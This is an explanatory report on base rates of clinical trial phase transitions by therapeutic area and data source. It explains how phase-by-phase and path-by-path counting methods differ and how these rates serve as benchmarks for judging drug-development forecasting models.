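# Base rates of clinical trial phase transitions, and their use in judging forecasting models

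## Clinical phases, transitions and base rates

A clinical trial is a study that tests a medical treatment in people. To sell a new drug in the United States, a company normally takes it through three phases of trials, each larger than the last, and then asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of published counts going back to 1963, estimates that roughly 80% to 91% of drugs fail between the first human trial and approval, with the highest failure rates in the 2000s and 2010s.

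Analysts have also counted the failures in each phase, so anyone can look up how often drugs at a given stage move on to the next. That share, the base rate, is the natural first estimate of a new drug's chance of advancing. Forecasts by people or computer models are usually judged by whether they improve on it.

### What each phase tests

In Phase I, researchers give the drug to people for the first time to learn how the body handles it and how much of it a person can tolerate. These studies generally enrol 20 to 80 healthy volunteers or patients, according to the US regulation (eCFR, *Phases of an investigation*). Researchers raise the dose, record the side effects and, if the design allows, look for early signs of benefit. They test cancer drugs in people who have the cancer instead of healthy volunteers, according to FDA's *Step 3*. Phase I takes several months. At the end the sponsor,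 the company or institution responsible for the trials, decides whether it has a tolerable dose worth trying against the disease.

Phase II is the first controlled test in patients with the disease. It usually enrolls no more than several hundred of them and lasts from several months to two years. Under the regulation, its purpose is to evaluate effectiveness, but FDA's patient page warns that these studies "aren't large enough to show whether the drug will be beneficial". The sponsor must therefore decide whether to pay for Phase III based on evidence that is often unclear. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) cites estimates of 30 to 150 million dollars for a single pivotal study, the kind of trial used to support an application for approval.

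Phase III trials enrol from several hundred to several thousand patients and run for one to four years. They are large and long enough to measure the benefit with some precision and to reveal side effects that were too rare or too slow to appear in earlier trials. The sponsor then decides whether the results justify applying for approval.

Some drugs do not follow this order. The regulation allows phases to overlap, and some sponsors skip one. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) gives the example of aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, which skipped Phase II based on its Phase I data.

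The last stage is the regulatory filing, when the regulator reviews the evidence. The sponsor submits a New Drug Application, or a biologics licence application for products such as antibodies, with the results of every study from the animal work onwards. According to FDA's *Step 4*, reviewers may refuse an incomplete application; otherwise they have 6 to 10 months, after which a senior official decides. This is the only stage that ends with a regulator's decision, though if FDA asks for more studies, the sponsor can choose whether to do them or stop development.

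The law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance, states that the drug's benefits must also outweigh its risks. For a long time, the agency by default expected two well-controlled trials, because an inert substance will pass one trial by luck about 250 times in 10,000, but two trials only about 6 times. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary of FDA announced that the default would become one well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory findings on how the drug works or data from a related disease.

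Practice was already moving that way. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed the new drugs that FDA approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of supporting studies was one. Still, transition rates from the 2010s reflect decisions that sponsors and reviewers made under the older default, and it is too early to know how much the new default will change those rates.

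### Programmes and transitions

Most of these counts are of programmes, where a programme is one drug in development for one disease. A drug that its maker tests against both epilepsy and migraine counts as two programmes, and it can fail in one and succeed in the other. Counting programmes instead of drugs gives much larger totals. Wong and colleagues counted 41,040 industry development paths, their term for a programme's course through the phases, for 15,102 drugs.

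A phase transition is a programme's exit from a phase, in either direction. The programme may advance, which means entering the next phase or, from the filing stage, winning approval. Or the sponsor may stop development, and that exit is a suspension. (The word suggests a pause, but in these counts it means that the programme has left.) The transition rate is the share of exits that are advances:

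transition rate = advanced ÷ (advanced + suspended)

This fraction excludes programmes whose trials are still running. Suppose 100 programmes are in Phase II at some point during a study, and by the end of it 15 have advanced, 35 have stopped and 50 are still under way. The transition rate is 15 out of the 50 that advanced or stopped, or 30%, rather than 15 out of 100.

The likelihood of approval is the probability that a programme now in a given phase eventually wins approval. Since a programme must clear every remaining stage, the simplest estimate multiplies the remaining rates. The most widely quoted set comes from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), a US trade association, which published it in 2021 with two data firms; BIO's *New Clinical Development Success Rates 2011-2020 Report* covers a decade of transitions in all areas of medicine. For a programme entering Phase I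 the sum is:

0.520 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 = 0.079, or 7.9%

Here is the same arithmetic applied to 1,000 programmes that start together.

| Stage | Transition rate | Programmes entering the stage | Likelihood of approval from this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 52.0% | 1,000 | 7.9% |
| Phase II | 28.9% | 520 | 15.1% |
| Phase III | 57.8% | 150 | 52.4% |
| Filing | 90.6% | 87 | 90.6% |

About 79 of the 1,000 reach approval. Phase II has the lowest transition rate. The two percentage columns are easy to confuse. A programme in Phase II has a 28.9% chance of reaching Phase III and a 15.1% chance of reaching the market, so a forecast of "success" is unclear unless the forecaster says which outcome they mean.

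According to FDA's patient page, about 70% of drugs move from Phase I to the next phase, 33% move on from Phase II and 25 to 30% move on from Phase III. Multiplying these rates gives an overall likelihood of approval of about 6 to 7%, which is close to BIO's, even though the Phase I and Phase III rates are far from BIO's. The overall likelihood is therefore a poor check on the individual phase rates. Wong and colleagues estimated a 13.8% likelihood of approval from Phase I, compared with 9.6% and 10.4% in two earlier studies, and thought their method of filling in missing trials might explain the difference.

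### Advancing is a decision

A transition rate measures how often sponsors advance drugs to the next phase, so the Phase II rate is not the share of drugs that work. Under Wong and colleagues' definitions, a sponsor whose trial has met its objectives can still choose either to start the next phase or to end development.

Sponsors sometimes drop drugs that work. The systematic review *Drug repurposing* describes Thymitaq, an experimental cancer drug that studies found "clearly active". Its developer, Agouron Pharmaceuticals, shelved it because its advantage over other treatments was too small to justify the money it still needed. Such cases are a minority, but not a negligible one. *Drug Development and the Use of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocytes*, a review article, reports a count by the analyst Harrison of 218 failures between Phase II and filing in 2013 to 2015. Of the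 174 with a stated reason, 52% failed for efficacy, 24% for safety, 15% for strategic reasons and 6% for commercial reasons. Filipova and colleagues pooled many such counts and attributed 77% of failures to biological causes, close to the 76% that efficacy and safety account for in Harrison's count. Their remainder mixes business reasons with undisclosed ones, so it does not measure the share of good drugs that companies dropped.

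The opposite error, advancing a drug on thin evidence, has a long history in Alzheimer's disease. *The need for thorough phase II studies in medicines development* (Gray, Fleet and Winblad, 2015) argued that sponsors had commonly taken drugs for mild to moderate disease into Phase III without Phase II clinical data, relying on biomarkers alone. A biomarker is a biological measurement, such as the amount of a protein in the brain, that stands in for how the patient is doing. The paper described this practice as an important factor in a decade in which every drug that advanced to Phase III failed there.

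Guth (2026), in *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine*, goes further and blames institutions. Of the 12 largest Alzheimer's trials since 2010, 11 targeted amyloid, the protein that forms plaques in patients' brains, and 10 stopped for futility or lack of efficacy. Guth argues that sunk costs and regulatory habit kept pushing sponsors to continue. The trial record shows that sponsors did continue, but Guth infers the pressures on them from public documents and concedes that several newer drugs with other targets also failed.

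Approval is stronger evidence than advancement that a drug works, but it isn't proof. Prasad and Makary acknowledge that FDA, even with its two-trial default, approved many products that later proved ineffective or had serious safety problems.

Whether a drug will work and whether its programme will advance are therefore separate questions for a forecaster. A biologist who always knew whether a drug would work would still sometimes be wrong about whether its programme would advance, because that also depends on the sponsor's cash, its other projects and its competitors' recent announcements.

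### Base rates and reference classes

Suppose a company is running a Phase II trial of a new epilepsy pill. If you know nothing about the chemistry or the company, you can still estimate the pill's chance of reaching Phase III from past Phase II programmes. About 29 in 100 advanced, so your estimate would be 29%. This is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in a group of past cases (the reference class), used as the starting forecast for a new case.

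But the pill is at once a Phase II programme, a neurology programme, an epilepsy programme and perhaps a small company's only programme, and each of these groups has its own rate. The differences can be large. *Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline* (Cummings and colleagues, 2014) found that only 8% of Alzheimer's compounds registered in Phase II between 2002 and 2012 went on to Phase III, though its counting method differed slightly from BIO's, which may explain some of the gap from BIO's 28.9%.

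A narrow reference class resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer past cases, so individual decisions affect its rate more. In a class of ten past programmes, the rate would change by ten percentage points if one sponsor had decided differently.

For any class, the base rate is free and can be read from a table without knowing anything else about the drug. A forecaster who charges money, or a model that takes months to build, therefore has to do better than the table. Accuracy is the obvious way to measure this, but it is misleading. If 29 of 100 Phase II programmes will advance, someone who predicts suspension for all 100 is right 71 times. A vendor could truthfully advertise 71% accuracy for a model that had learned only that most programmes stop.

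Useful forecasts separate the programmes from one another. Imagine a model that gives 30 of the 100 programmes a 60% chance and the other 70 a 15% chance. If about 18 of the first group and 11 of the second then advance, the model has told its users something that the flat 29% could not, namely where to look. But if both groups advance at 29%, the distinctions were noise. Anyone who backed the 30 favourites paid for that noise, and would have done better with the table. So a set of forecasts that merely matches the base rate adds nothing, and a set that falls short of it does harm. (One forecast on its own can show neither. A programme with a 15% chance does sometimes advance.)

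### Who uses the rates

Drug companies use base rates to value a pipeline, the collection of programmes they have in development. If a drug would be worth $1 billion on the day of approval, its programme is worth 7.9% of that, or $79 million, on entering Phase I, before accounting for trial costs and the years of waiting. On entering Phase III, it is worth about $524 million. Using Wong and colleagues' 13.8% instead of BIO's 7.9% raises the Phase I value of the same drug from $79 million to $138 million. BIO presents its rates as an aid to valuing both companies' pipelines and investors' portfolios.

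Investors make the same calculation, often with less information about the drug. Wong and colleagues warn that without up-to-date estimates, investors may misjudge the risk and value of drug development, harming patients as well as themselves. An investor who overvalues a programme might pay 138 million for one worth 79 million, while undervaluing a programme can leave a promising drug without funding.

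The third group of users tests forecasting models, with the base rate as the benchmark. A model's score, whether it measures how close forecasts are to outcomes or how well the model ranks successes above failures, is hard to interpret until the tester has calculated the base rate's score on the same programmes. The choice of base rate matters as much as the choice of score. On a test made up largely of Alzheimer's programmes, a model could beat the all-medicine figure of 28.9% just by giving every programme a low probability.

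## Finding the published rates for each therapeutic area

Most of the success rates that people quote for drug development come from Biomedtracker, a subscription database. Its analysts follow drugs through development in the United States, using press releases, investor calls, medical meetings and direct contact with companies. Every few years, its owners and their partners calculate the transition rate for each phase from the last nine or ten years of records and publish the results.

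The first of four counts appeared in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2014 and gave a 10.4% likelihood of approval from Phase I for 2003 to 2011. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, credits that article with setting the industry's 10% benchmark. BIO's *Clinical Development Success Rates 2006-2015* (2016) gives 9.6%, and its 2021 report gives the 7.9% cited in the previous section, for 2011 to 2020. Chancellor works for Citeline, the company that now runs Biomedtracker, and his own update gives 6.7% for 2014 to 2023.

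Other groups have used different records. Wong and colleagues calculated their 13.8% from Trialtrove and Pharmaprojects, two of Biomedtracker's sister databases. The IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a company that runs clinical trials and sells health data, calculates a new rate every year. *Evolution of drug development* (Aitken, 2024), by the institute's director, gives the yearly rates for 2014 to 2023, which average 11.9%. An academic team that used only ClinicalTrials.gov, the public registry of trials, found an overall rate of around 5% in recent years.

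| Source | Period | Records | Sample | Likelihood of approval from Phase I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature Biotechnology* article, 2014 | 2003–2011 | Biomedtracker | 7,372 programmes, 5,820 transitions | 10.4% |
| BIO, 2016 | 2006–2015 | Biomedtracker | 7,455 programmes, 9,985 transitions | 9.6% |
| BIO, 2021 | 2011–2020 | Biomedtracker | 9,704 programmes, 12,728 transitions | 7.9% |
| Chancellor, 2024 | 2014–2023 | Biomedtracker | 10,954 programmes | 6.7% |
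| Wong and colleagues, 2018 | 2000–2015 | Trialtrove, Pharmaprojects | 41,040 programmes, 67,752 transitions | 13.8% |
| Registry count | 2015–2023 | ClinicalTrials.gov | 20,398 programmes since 2001 | about 5% |
| Aitken, 2024 | 2014–2023 | IQVIA Pipeline Intelligence | ten yearly rates | 11.9% |

The highest figure is nearly three times the lowest, though all describe roughly the same industry. Some of the gap comes from the years covered, and much of it from the method. When the academic team applied its registry method to 2003–2011, it got 10.0%, very close to Biomedtracker's 10.4% for the same years. So two separate sets of records can give similar rates when the period and the calculation method match.

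The IQVIA average is the plain mean of ten yearly rates, including an exceptional 24.5% in 2015. Multiplying IQVIA's ten-year average rates for the four stages (52%, 39%, 64% and 86%) gives 11.2% instead.

### Rates by area and phase

An all-medicine rate is a poor starting point for most drugs because rates differ so much between therapeutic areas. The table below gives BIO's rates for 2006–2015, with the number of transitions behind each rate in brackets. The last column gives Chancellor's likelihoods of approval for 2014–2023. BIO's 2021 report has more recent rates for each phase, covering 2011–2020, with the same breakdown by area.

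| Area | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III | Filing | Likelihood of approval from Phase I, 2006–2015 | Same, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hematology | 73.3% (86) | 56.6% (83) | 75.0% (64) | 84.0% (50) | 26.1% | 19.1% |
| Infectious disease | 69.5% (347) | 42.7% (286) | 72.7% (150) | 88.7% (133) | 19.1% | 8.4% |
| Ophthalmology | 84.8% (66) | 44.6% (101) | 58.3% (60) | 77.5% (40) | 17.1% | 11.2% |
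| Metabolic | 61.1% (95) | 45.2% (84) | 71.4% (35) | 77.8% (27) | 15.3% | 14.8% |
| Gastroenterology | 75.6% (41) | 35.7% (56) | 60.6% (33) | 92.3% (26) | 15.1% | 5.6% |
| Allergy | 67.6% (37) | 32.5% (40) | 71.4% (14) | 93.8% (16) | 14.7% | 10.1% |
| Endocrine | 58.9% (299) | 40.1% (242) | 65.0% (143) | 86.0% (107) | 13.2% | 5.4% |
| Respiratory | 65.3% (150) | 29.1% (196) | 71.1% (45) | 94.6% (37) | 12.8% | 4.5% |
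| Urology | 57.1% (21) | 32.7% (52) | 71.4% (21) | 85.7% (14) | 11.4% | – |
| Autoimmune | 65.7% (297) | 31.7% (319) | 62.2% (135) | 86.0% (86) | 11.1% | 9.3% |
| Neurology | 59.1% (462) | 29.7% (465) | 57.4% (216) | 83.2% (161) | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| Cardiovascular | 58.9% (209) | 24.1% (237) | 55.5% (110) | 84.2% (76) | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Psychiatry | 53.9% (154) | 23.7% (169) | 55.7% (70) | 87.9% (58) | 6.2% | 8.8% |
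| Oncology | 62.8% (1,222) | 24.6% (1,416) | 40.1% (349) | 82.4% (176) | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| Other | 66.7% (96) | 39.7% (116) | 69.6% (46) | 88.4% (43) | 16.3% | – |
| All areas | 63.2% (3,582) | 30.7% (3,862) | 58.1% (1,491) | 85.3% (1,050) | 9.6% | 6.7% |

("Other" collects the areas with fewer than 100 transitions, such as dermatology and kidney disease. Chancellor lists those two separately, at 17.0% and 6.4%. Gastroenterology leaves out inflammatory bowel disease.)

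Success rates vary most between therapeutic areas in Phase II. In 2006–2015, the Phase II rate ranged from 23.7% in psychiatry to 56.6% in hematology (blood disorders), a factor of 2.4. In the 2021 edition, BIO found a wider spread, from 15.0% in urology to 48.1% in hematology, a factor of 3.2. Rates at filing ranged only from 77.5% to 94.6%, a factor of 1.2.

The likelihood of approval is the product of four phase transition rates, so comparing areas one rate at a time shows how much each phase matters. Hematology's likelihood was 26.1% and oncology's was 5.1%. Replacing hematology's Phase II rate with oncology's lowers hematology's likelihood to 11.4%, while replacing only its filing rate lowers it to 25.6%. Someone forecasting a filing therefore loses little accuracy by using the all-medicine rate, but someone forecasting a Phase II programme could be wrong by a factor of two.

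The filing rates are close together partly because of how BIO counts them. If FDA rejects an application, the sponsor can fix the problem and refile, and BIO counts the programme as a success if FDA eventually approves it, even after four rejections. First-review approval rates differ more between areas. FDA approved nearly 80% of original oncology applications the first time but only 37% of psychiatric ones, though both areas eventually reached around 90%. Forecasters predicting a first-review decision therefore need the first-review rate, which BIO also publishes.

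The bracketed numbers matter as much as the percentages because they indicate how precise each rate is. Oncology's Phase II rate is based on 1,416 transitions, so chance alone would move it by only about two percentage points in either direction. Urology's is based on 52, of which 17 were advances, so its margin is about 13 points. In the next edition, urology's Phase II rate was 15.0%, less than half as high. Some of that fall may be real, but a rate based on so few transitions can change a lot by chance.

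The order of the areas also depends on the source. Wong and colleagues also put oncology last, at 3.4%, but in their data cardiovascular drugs have a 25.5% likelihood of approval, about the same as infectious disease and well above the all-medicine figure. BIO ranks cardiovascular drugs third from the bottom, at 6.6%. Chance does not explain the gap, since the standard error of Wong and colleagues' cardiovascular figure is 0.9 points. They also combine neurology and psychiatry into a single central nervous system group, at 15.0%, and list vaccines separately, which have the highest rate, at 33.4%. A rate from one source's "cardiovascular" or "infectious disease" row therefore can't simply be used in place of the same row in another.

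Programmes can also be divided by features other than disease area. BIO (2021) reports a 17% likelihood of approval for rare disease therapies and 12.4% for immuno-oncology drugs, which treat cancer through the patient's immune system. The immuno-oncology rate is more than double the rate for all cancer drugs, which was 5.1% in BIO's previous edition and 4.7% in Chancellor's figures. Wong and colleagues found a similar gap between trials that used a biomarker to select patients (10.3%) and trials that did not (5.5%).

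### Why the headline number keeps falling

The totals in the four Biomedtracker editions fall from 10.4% to 9.6%, 7.9% and then 6.7%, but BIO warns against comparing its 2016 and 2021 totals, and the phase rates show why. The last column leaves out Phase I and multiplies the other three rates.

| Period | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III | Filing | Likelihood of approval from Phase I | Likelihood of approval from Phase II |
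|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2011 | 64.5% | 32.4% | 60.1% | 83.2% | 10.4% | 16.2% |
| 2006–2015 | 63.2% | 30.7% | 58.1% | 85.3% | 9.6% | 15.3% |
| 2011–2020 | 52.0% | 28.9% | 57.8% | 90.6% | 7.9% | 15.1% |
| 2014–2023 | 47.3% | 28.0% | 55.0% | 91.8% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

Between the 2016 and 2021 editions, a programme's chance of approval from Phase II onwards barely changed, from 15.3% to 15.1%. Almost all of the fall in the overall chance of approval came from the Phase I transition rate, which dropped 11 percentage points. David Thomas, a co-author of both the 2014 article and the 2021 report, attributed the fall to small firms, which he said were developing more of the drugs and were more willing to disclose early failures.

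If that is right, much of the change comes from what analysts could see. BIO had already noted in its 2016 edition that some larger companies may not consider a failed Phase I programme important enough to announce. Suppose 1,000 programmes leave Phase I, of which 520 advance and 480 stop, a true rate of 52%. If 177 of the 480 stop unannounced, the database records 520 advances and 303 suspensions, for a measured rate of 63.2%, the 2016 figure. Nobody knows how many failures went unannounced, but the example explains the warning, because better disclosure would lower the measured rate even if drugs failed as often as before.

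The editions also overlap: the 2016 and 2021 windows share the five years from 2011 to 2015, and the last two share seven years. As a result, a sharp shift in a few recent years shows up only gradually in a ten-year rate.

Over shorter, three-year periods, Chancellor finds that the Phase I rate fell from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40% in 2021–2023. Chancellor attributes the fall to a change in how companies use Phase I. They used to treat it as a safety check in healthy volunteers, but now they increasingly enrol patients and look for early signs that the drug works. If that is right, the lower rate is good news, because companies are stopping weak programmes before paying for larger trials.

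If companies were weeding out more weak drugs in Phase I, the surviving drugs should do better in Phase II and Phase III. Chancellor finds that both of those rates also fell, though by less. The latest dip in Phase III worries him. The targets may have become harder at the same time, which would hide the benefit of better weeding. Chancellor suggests that companies have used up many of the easier targets, and that new drugs must now beat more existing ones. The transition rates alone can't separate these causes from better disclosure.

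Chancellor also blames the industry's shift towards cancer, where rates are low. That shift does lower the average, but it can't be the whole explanation, because rates also fell within individual areas. The likelihood of approval fell in twelve of the thirteen areas that appear in both of the last two columns of the table by area (psychiatry is the exception). The steepest proportional fall was in respiratory disease, from 12.8% to 4.5%. Infectious disease fell by more than half, from 19.1% to 8.4%, probably in part because of the rush of COVID-19 programmes after 2020, most of which failed.

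### Other series, and the years since 2023

Other databases also show higher rates in the 1990s, but they do not show a smooth fall since then. *Trends in clinical success rates* (Smietana, Siatkowski and Møller, 2016), by analysts at the consultancy McKinsey, estimated the chance of going from Phase I to launch at 16.4% for 1996–1999, 10.8%, 10.0% and 7.5% for the next three four-year periods, and 11.6% for 2012–2014. Over a longer span, Filipova and colleagues collected data for 60 partly overlapping periods from 25 publications, with samples ranging from 58 compounds to 21,143. Because sample sizes vary so much, a small change between two periods means little.

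IQVIA's yearly series continues from where McKinsey's ends. Aitken reports a composite rate, IQVIA's name for the product of the four stage rates, of 15.0% in 2014 and 24.5% in 2015. The rate then fell to 8.8% in 2019 and 5.9% in 2022, before recovering to 10.8% in 2023. The recovery came from higher success rates in Phase I (39% to 48%), Phase III (55% to 66%) and filing (71% to 87%), while the Phase II rate fell by one percentage point. A rate for all medicines that can nearly double in a year isn't a good base rate by itself, and any single year's figure can mislead.

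Results also depend on whose drugs one counts. *Trends in clinical success rates and therapeutic focus* (Dowden and Munro, 2019) used data from CMR International, which collects figures from drug companies, to estimate the probability of launch for new active substances. According to Endpoints News' *PhI may still be a killing field of failure*, the data covered 30 large and mid-sized companies, including 16 of the top 20, from 2010 to 2018. The odds for drugs entering Phase III improved substantially over that time. But in IQVIA's series, which covers companies of every size, the Phase III rate fell from 74% in 2014 to 62% in 2018. Large companies may have become more selective about what they take into Phase III while the many small firms did not, though differences in counting could also explain some of the gap.

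Less free information is available for the years after 2023, and most of it covers the whole industry rather than individual therapeutic areas. In 2024 the Phase III rate rose again while the Phase I and Phase II rates declined, according to IQVIA's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics* (2025). *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that industry-wide success rates did not change from 2024 to 2025.

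Roland found that among small companies, programmes that used artificial intelligence, mostly to design the molecule, had a Phase I success rate of 75% over the latest three years, well above similar programmes without it. Their Phase II rate was about the same as everyone else's, and too few had left Phase III to analyse. Roland points out that the group is small, because IQVIA included only programmes whose use of AI it could verify. The Phase I rate may also be inflated, because sponsors decide which drugs advance, and a young company that has built its reputation on its AI platform has a strong reason to keep its first drugs going. Comparing it with other small companies removes some of that effect but probably not all of it. For now, 75% is too uncertain to use as the Phase I base rate for an AI-designed drug, and it is not a reason to expect a better than usual chance in Phase II.

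Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials 2025* (2026) reports a "success rate" of 36% for industry-sponsored trials in 2025, up from 33% in 2024. This is the share of trials that met their primary endpoint, the main result a trial sets out to measure. A sponsor can still drop a drug after a trial meets its endpoint, and one programme can include several trials in the same phase, so the 36% can't be used as a phase transition rate.

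It is also unclear which trials the percentages are a share of. Citeline counts 4,903 trials for 2024 and 4,364 for 2025. If the percentages applied to all of these, the number of trials that met their endpoints would have fallen from about 1,620 (33%) to about 1,570 (36%). But Citeline (2026) describes a significant increase in that number, so the percentages may leave out trials with no reported result.

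### Which figure to use, and what it costs

BIO's 2021 report is the best free source for forecasting whether a programme will advance from its present phase. It gives a rate for each area and phase, along with the number of transitions, so a reader can judge how reliable each rate is. Chancellor's update is three years newer, but it gives phase rates only for all diseases together. By area, it gives only the likelihood of approval from Phase I, so it suits someone valuing a new Phase I programme. For a Phase II neurology programme, BIO's neurology rate is a better choice than Chancellor's newer rate for all areas, because the Phase II rate for all areas moved by less than a percentage point between the two editions, and the areas differ by much more than that.

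Someone testing a model on past programmes should take the base rate from a period that ended before the outcomes the model is meant to predict. For programmes that left their phase between 2016 and 2019, that means using the 2006–2015 report, because the newer reports include those outcomes.

Wong and colleagues are the better source for questions about a programme's whole course or about a drug's lead indication, the disease for which it is furthest along. They find a 21.6% likelihood of approval for lead indications, and they give standard errors, which BIO does not. But their data stop in October 2015, so their rates don't cover the later years, when the Biomedtracker figure kept falling. Dowden and Munro's population is the closest match for large companies, and IQVIA's series is the obvious choice for year-by-year changes.

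A forecaster should take all the phase rates from the same source. Wong and colleagues report a Phase II rate of 58.3%, about double BIO's 28.9%, because they treat missing phases differently. Using their Phase II rate in BIO's 2021 calculation raises the likelihood of approval from 7.9% to 15.9%, which neither source supports.

Both BIO reports, Chancellor's paper, the article by Wong and colleagues and Aitken's slides are free to read. The academic team behind the registry count also runs a free website, ClinSR, where users can calculate rates for a group of drugs they choose. The Biomedtracker records and Citeline's tool for making custom estimates from them both require subscriptions. The 2014 article and the short papers by the McKinsey and CMR analysts are in journals that charge for access.

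IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) is the most restricted of the recent sources. The summary is public, but the full report is free only to IQVIA's customers, and others must buy it. The report is view-only under a licence for one person, and buyers may not share it without written consent. Most readers therefore can't look up its rates when a forecaster uses them to score a model.

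## Working out how a rate was counted

BIO estimated the chance of approval from Phase I at 9.6%, while Wong and colleagues estimated it at 13.8%. The different periods they covered explain little of this gap. Wong and colleagues' data go back to 2000, but when they reran their calculation on 2006 to 2015, the years BIO had used, their estimate fell by only 0.6 percentage points.

Changing the method mattered far more. When they applied a version of BIO's calculation to their own records for 2000 to 2015, the likelihood of approval came out at 6.9%, half the 13.8% that their own method gave from the same database.

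### Two ways of counting

BIO uses the phase-by-phase method, the calculation already described: work out each phase's transition rate, then multiply the rates to get the likelihood of approval. If A is the number of recorded advances and S the number of stops:

phase-by-phase rate = A ÷ (A + S)

Wong and colleagues include the filing stage in Phase III, so they multiply three rates, while BIO multiplies four. The method doesn't require a programme's full history, but it assumes that the recorded exits are a fair sample of all exits.

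The path-by-path method, which Wong and colleagues introduced, follows each programme from its first phase to its last. If the records show Phase I and Phase III trials but no Phase II trial, the analyst infers that a Phase II trial took place and that the programme passed it. If M is the number of passes filled in this way:

path-by-path rate = (A + M) ÷ (A + M + S)

The likelihood of approval is then a direct count instead of a product:

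likelihood of approval = approved ÷ (all programmes in Phase I, recorded or inferred − programmes still running in any phase)

With no missing trials, M is zero and the two methods give the same rate for each phase. The two likelihoods can still differ if some programmes are unfinished, as the worked count below shows. When M is above zero, the path-by-path rate is always higher, because the method can only add successes. A programme that failed in an unrecorded trial does not appear in a later phase, so nobody can infer that the trial took place.

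Suppose that of 100 programmes in Phase I, 60 advance and 40 stop, and the database misses half of the Phase I trials at random. It records 30 advances and 20 stops. The other 30 advancing programmes appear in its Phase II records, but the other 20 stopped programmes do not appear at all. The phase-by-phase rate is 30 out of 50, or 60%, which is the true rate. The path-by-path rate also counts the 30 programmes first seen in Phase II, so it is 60 out of 80, or 75%.

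Now suppose the database records all 40 stops but only half of the 60 advances. The phase-by-phase rate is 30 out of 70, or 43%, and the path-by-path rate is 60 out of 100, which is correct. Which method is more accurate therefore depends on which records are missing.

When a phase is missing from a programme's record, Wong and colleagues infer that the programme passed it. They defend this on the ground that the records are fairly complete, since in the years they studied sponsors had to register a trial in advance to publish it in a major journal or use it in an application. But their own rates suggest that they inferred many passes. Across all areas, their Phase I rate is 66.4% path by path, which includes inferred passes, and 38.8% phase by phase, which does not. Both formulas use the same number of programmes with a recorded Phase I trial, so the number of inferred passes can be calculated.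 Roughly 13,800 programmes stopped in Phase I, 8,700 advanced from a recorded trial, and 18,500 have an inferred pass, so about two-thirds of the advances out of Phase I are inferred.

Many of those trials probably never happened. A drug with Phase I data from one disease can often go straight into Phase II for another. Wong and colleagues also follow the convention of counting a combined Phase I/II trial as Phase II, so a programme that starts with one is automatically counted as having passed Phase I. Neither kind of pass is evidence about the odds of a drug that still has to get through Phase I.

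### When silence counts as failure

A database can show that a trial ended without showing whether the sponsor then abandoned the programme. Wong and colleagues infer this with an algorithm that finds the highest phase on record for each pair of drug and disease and treats all lower phases as passed. It then measures the time from the end of the latest trial in that highest phase to 31 October 2015, when the data end. The algorithm treats the programme as ended if that time is more than 360 days for Phase I, 540 for Phase II or 900 for Phase III, and as still in progress otherwise.

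The 900 days allow about six months for the sponsor to prepare an application, six for FDA to decide whether to accept it for review, and 18 for a decision on approval.

If an epilepsy drug's only Phase II trial ended on 1 January 2014 and no Phase III trial had started when the data ended 668 days later, the programme counts as a stop. If the trial had ended on 1 August 2014, only 456 days would have passed, and the programme would count as in progress even if the sponsor had already abandoned it. A programme can also count as a stop while it is still active, for example if the data end while a small company is spending two years raising money for Phase III.

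The limits are a matter of judgement, and other analysts choose different ones. The academic registry count described earlier uses two years without a new trial for every phase, so a drug with no new trial for 18 months after Phase I is still active in that count but a failure in the other. The limit is counted from a trial's end date, which can also be uncertain. About 15% of Wong and colleagues' records lacked one, so they estimated it from the median duration of similar trials.

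They tested the algorithm by running it on only the ClinicalTrials.gov records, which cut the number of records by about 30%, and the success rates changed by less than 2.1 percentage points. This is reassuring about the data, but it doesn't test the method of inferring passes or the time limits, which were the same in both runs.

### The central nervous system, step by step

In Wong and colleagues' path-by-path results for their central nervous system group, 73.2% of programmes advance from Phase I, 51.9% from Phase II and 51.1% from Phase III to approval. These rates multiply to 19.4%, but Wong and colleagues report a 15.0% likelihood of approval.

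In *Part 1*, a follow-up article on cancer drugs, Wong, Siah and Lo warn that path-by-path rates do not multiply, which they attribute to the way they treat missing outcomes, so the mismatch is not an arithmetic error. The published counts of programmes with a known outcome in each phase show exactly where the difference arises. There were 4,924 in Phase I, 3,037 in Phase II and 1,156 in Phase III.

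| Step | Programmes | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Left Phase I | 4,924 | published |
| Advanced to Phase II | 3,604 | 73.2% of 4,924 |
| Left Phase II | 3,037 | published |
| Still in Phase II | 567 | 3,604 − 3,037 |
| Advanced to Phase III | 1,576 | 51.9% of 3,037 |
| Left Phase III | 1,156 | published |
| Still in Phase III | 420 | 1,576 − 1,156 |
| Approved | 591 | 51.1% of 1,156 |

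The formula for the likelihood of approval excludes the 987 programmes that were still running in Phase II or Phase III, which leaves a denominator of 4,924 − 987 = 3,937. Dividing 591 approvals by 3,937 gives the published figure of 15.0%.

Removing the unfinished programmes lowers the result because all of them had passed Phase I, and 420 had also passed Phase II. All 1,320 programmes that stopped in Phase I stay in the denominator, so the remaining group has a higher share of early failures than an ordinary intake of new programmes would.

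Multiplying the three rates amounts to assuming that the unfinished programmes will do as well as the finished ones. Of the 420 in Phase III, 51.1% would win approval, which is 215. Of the 567 in Phase II, 51.9% would advance and 51.1% of those would win approval, which is 150. Adding these to the 591 existing approvals gives 956 out of 4,924, or 19.4%. The 365 approvals that had not happened yet account for the gap between 15.0% and 19.4%.

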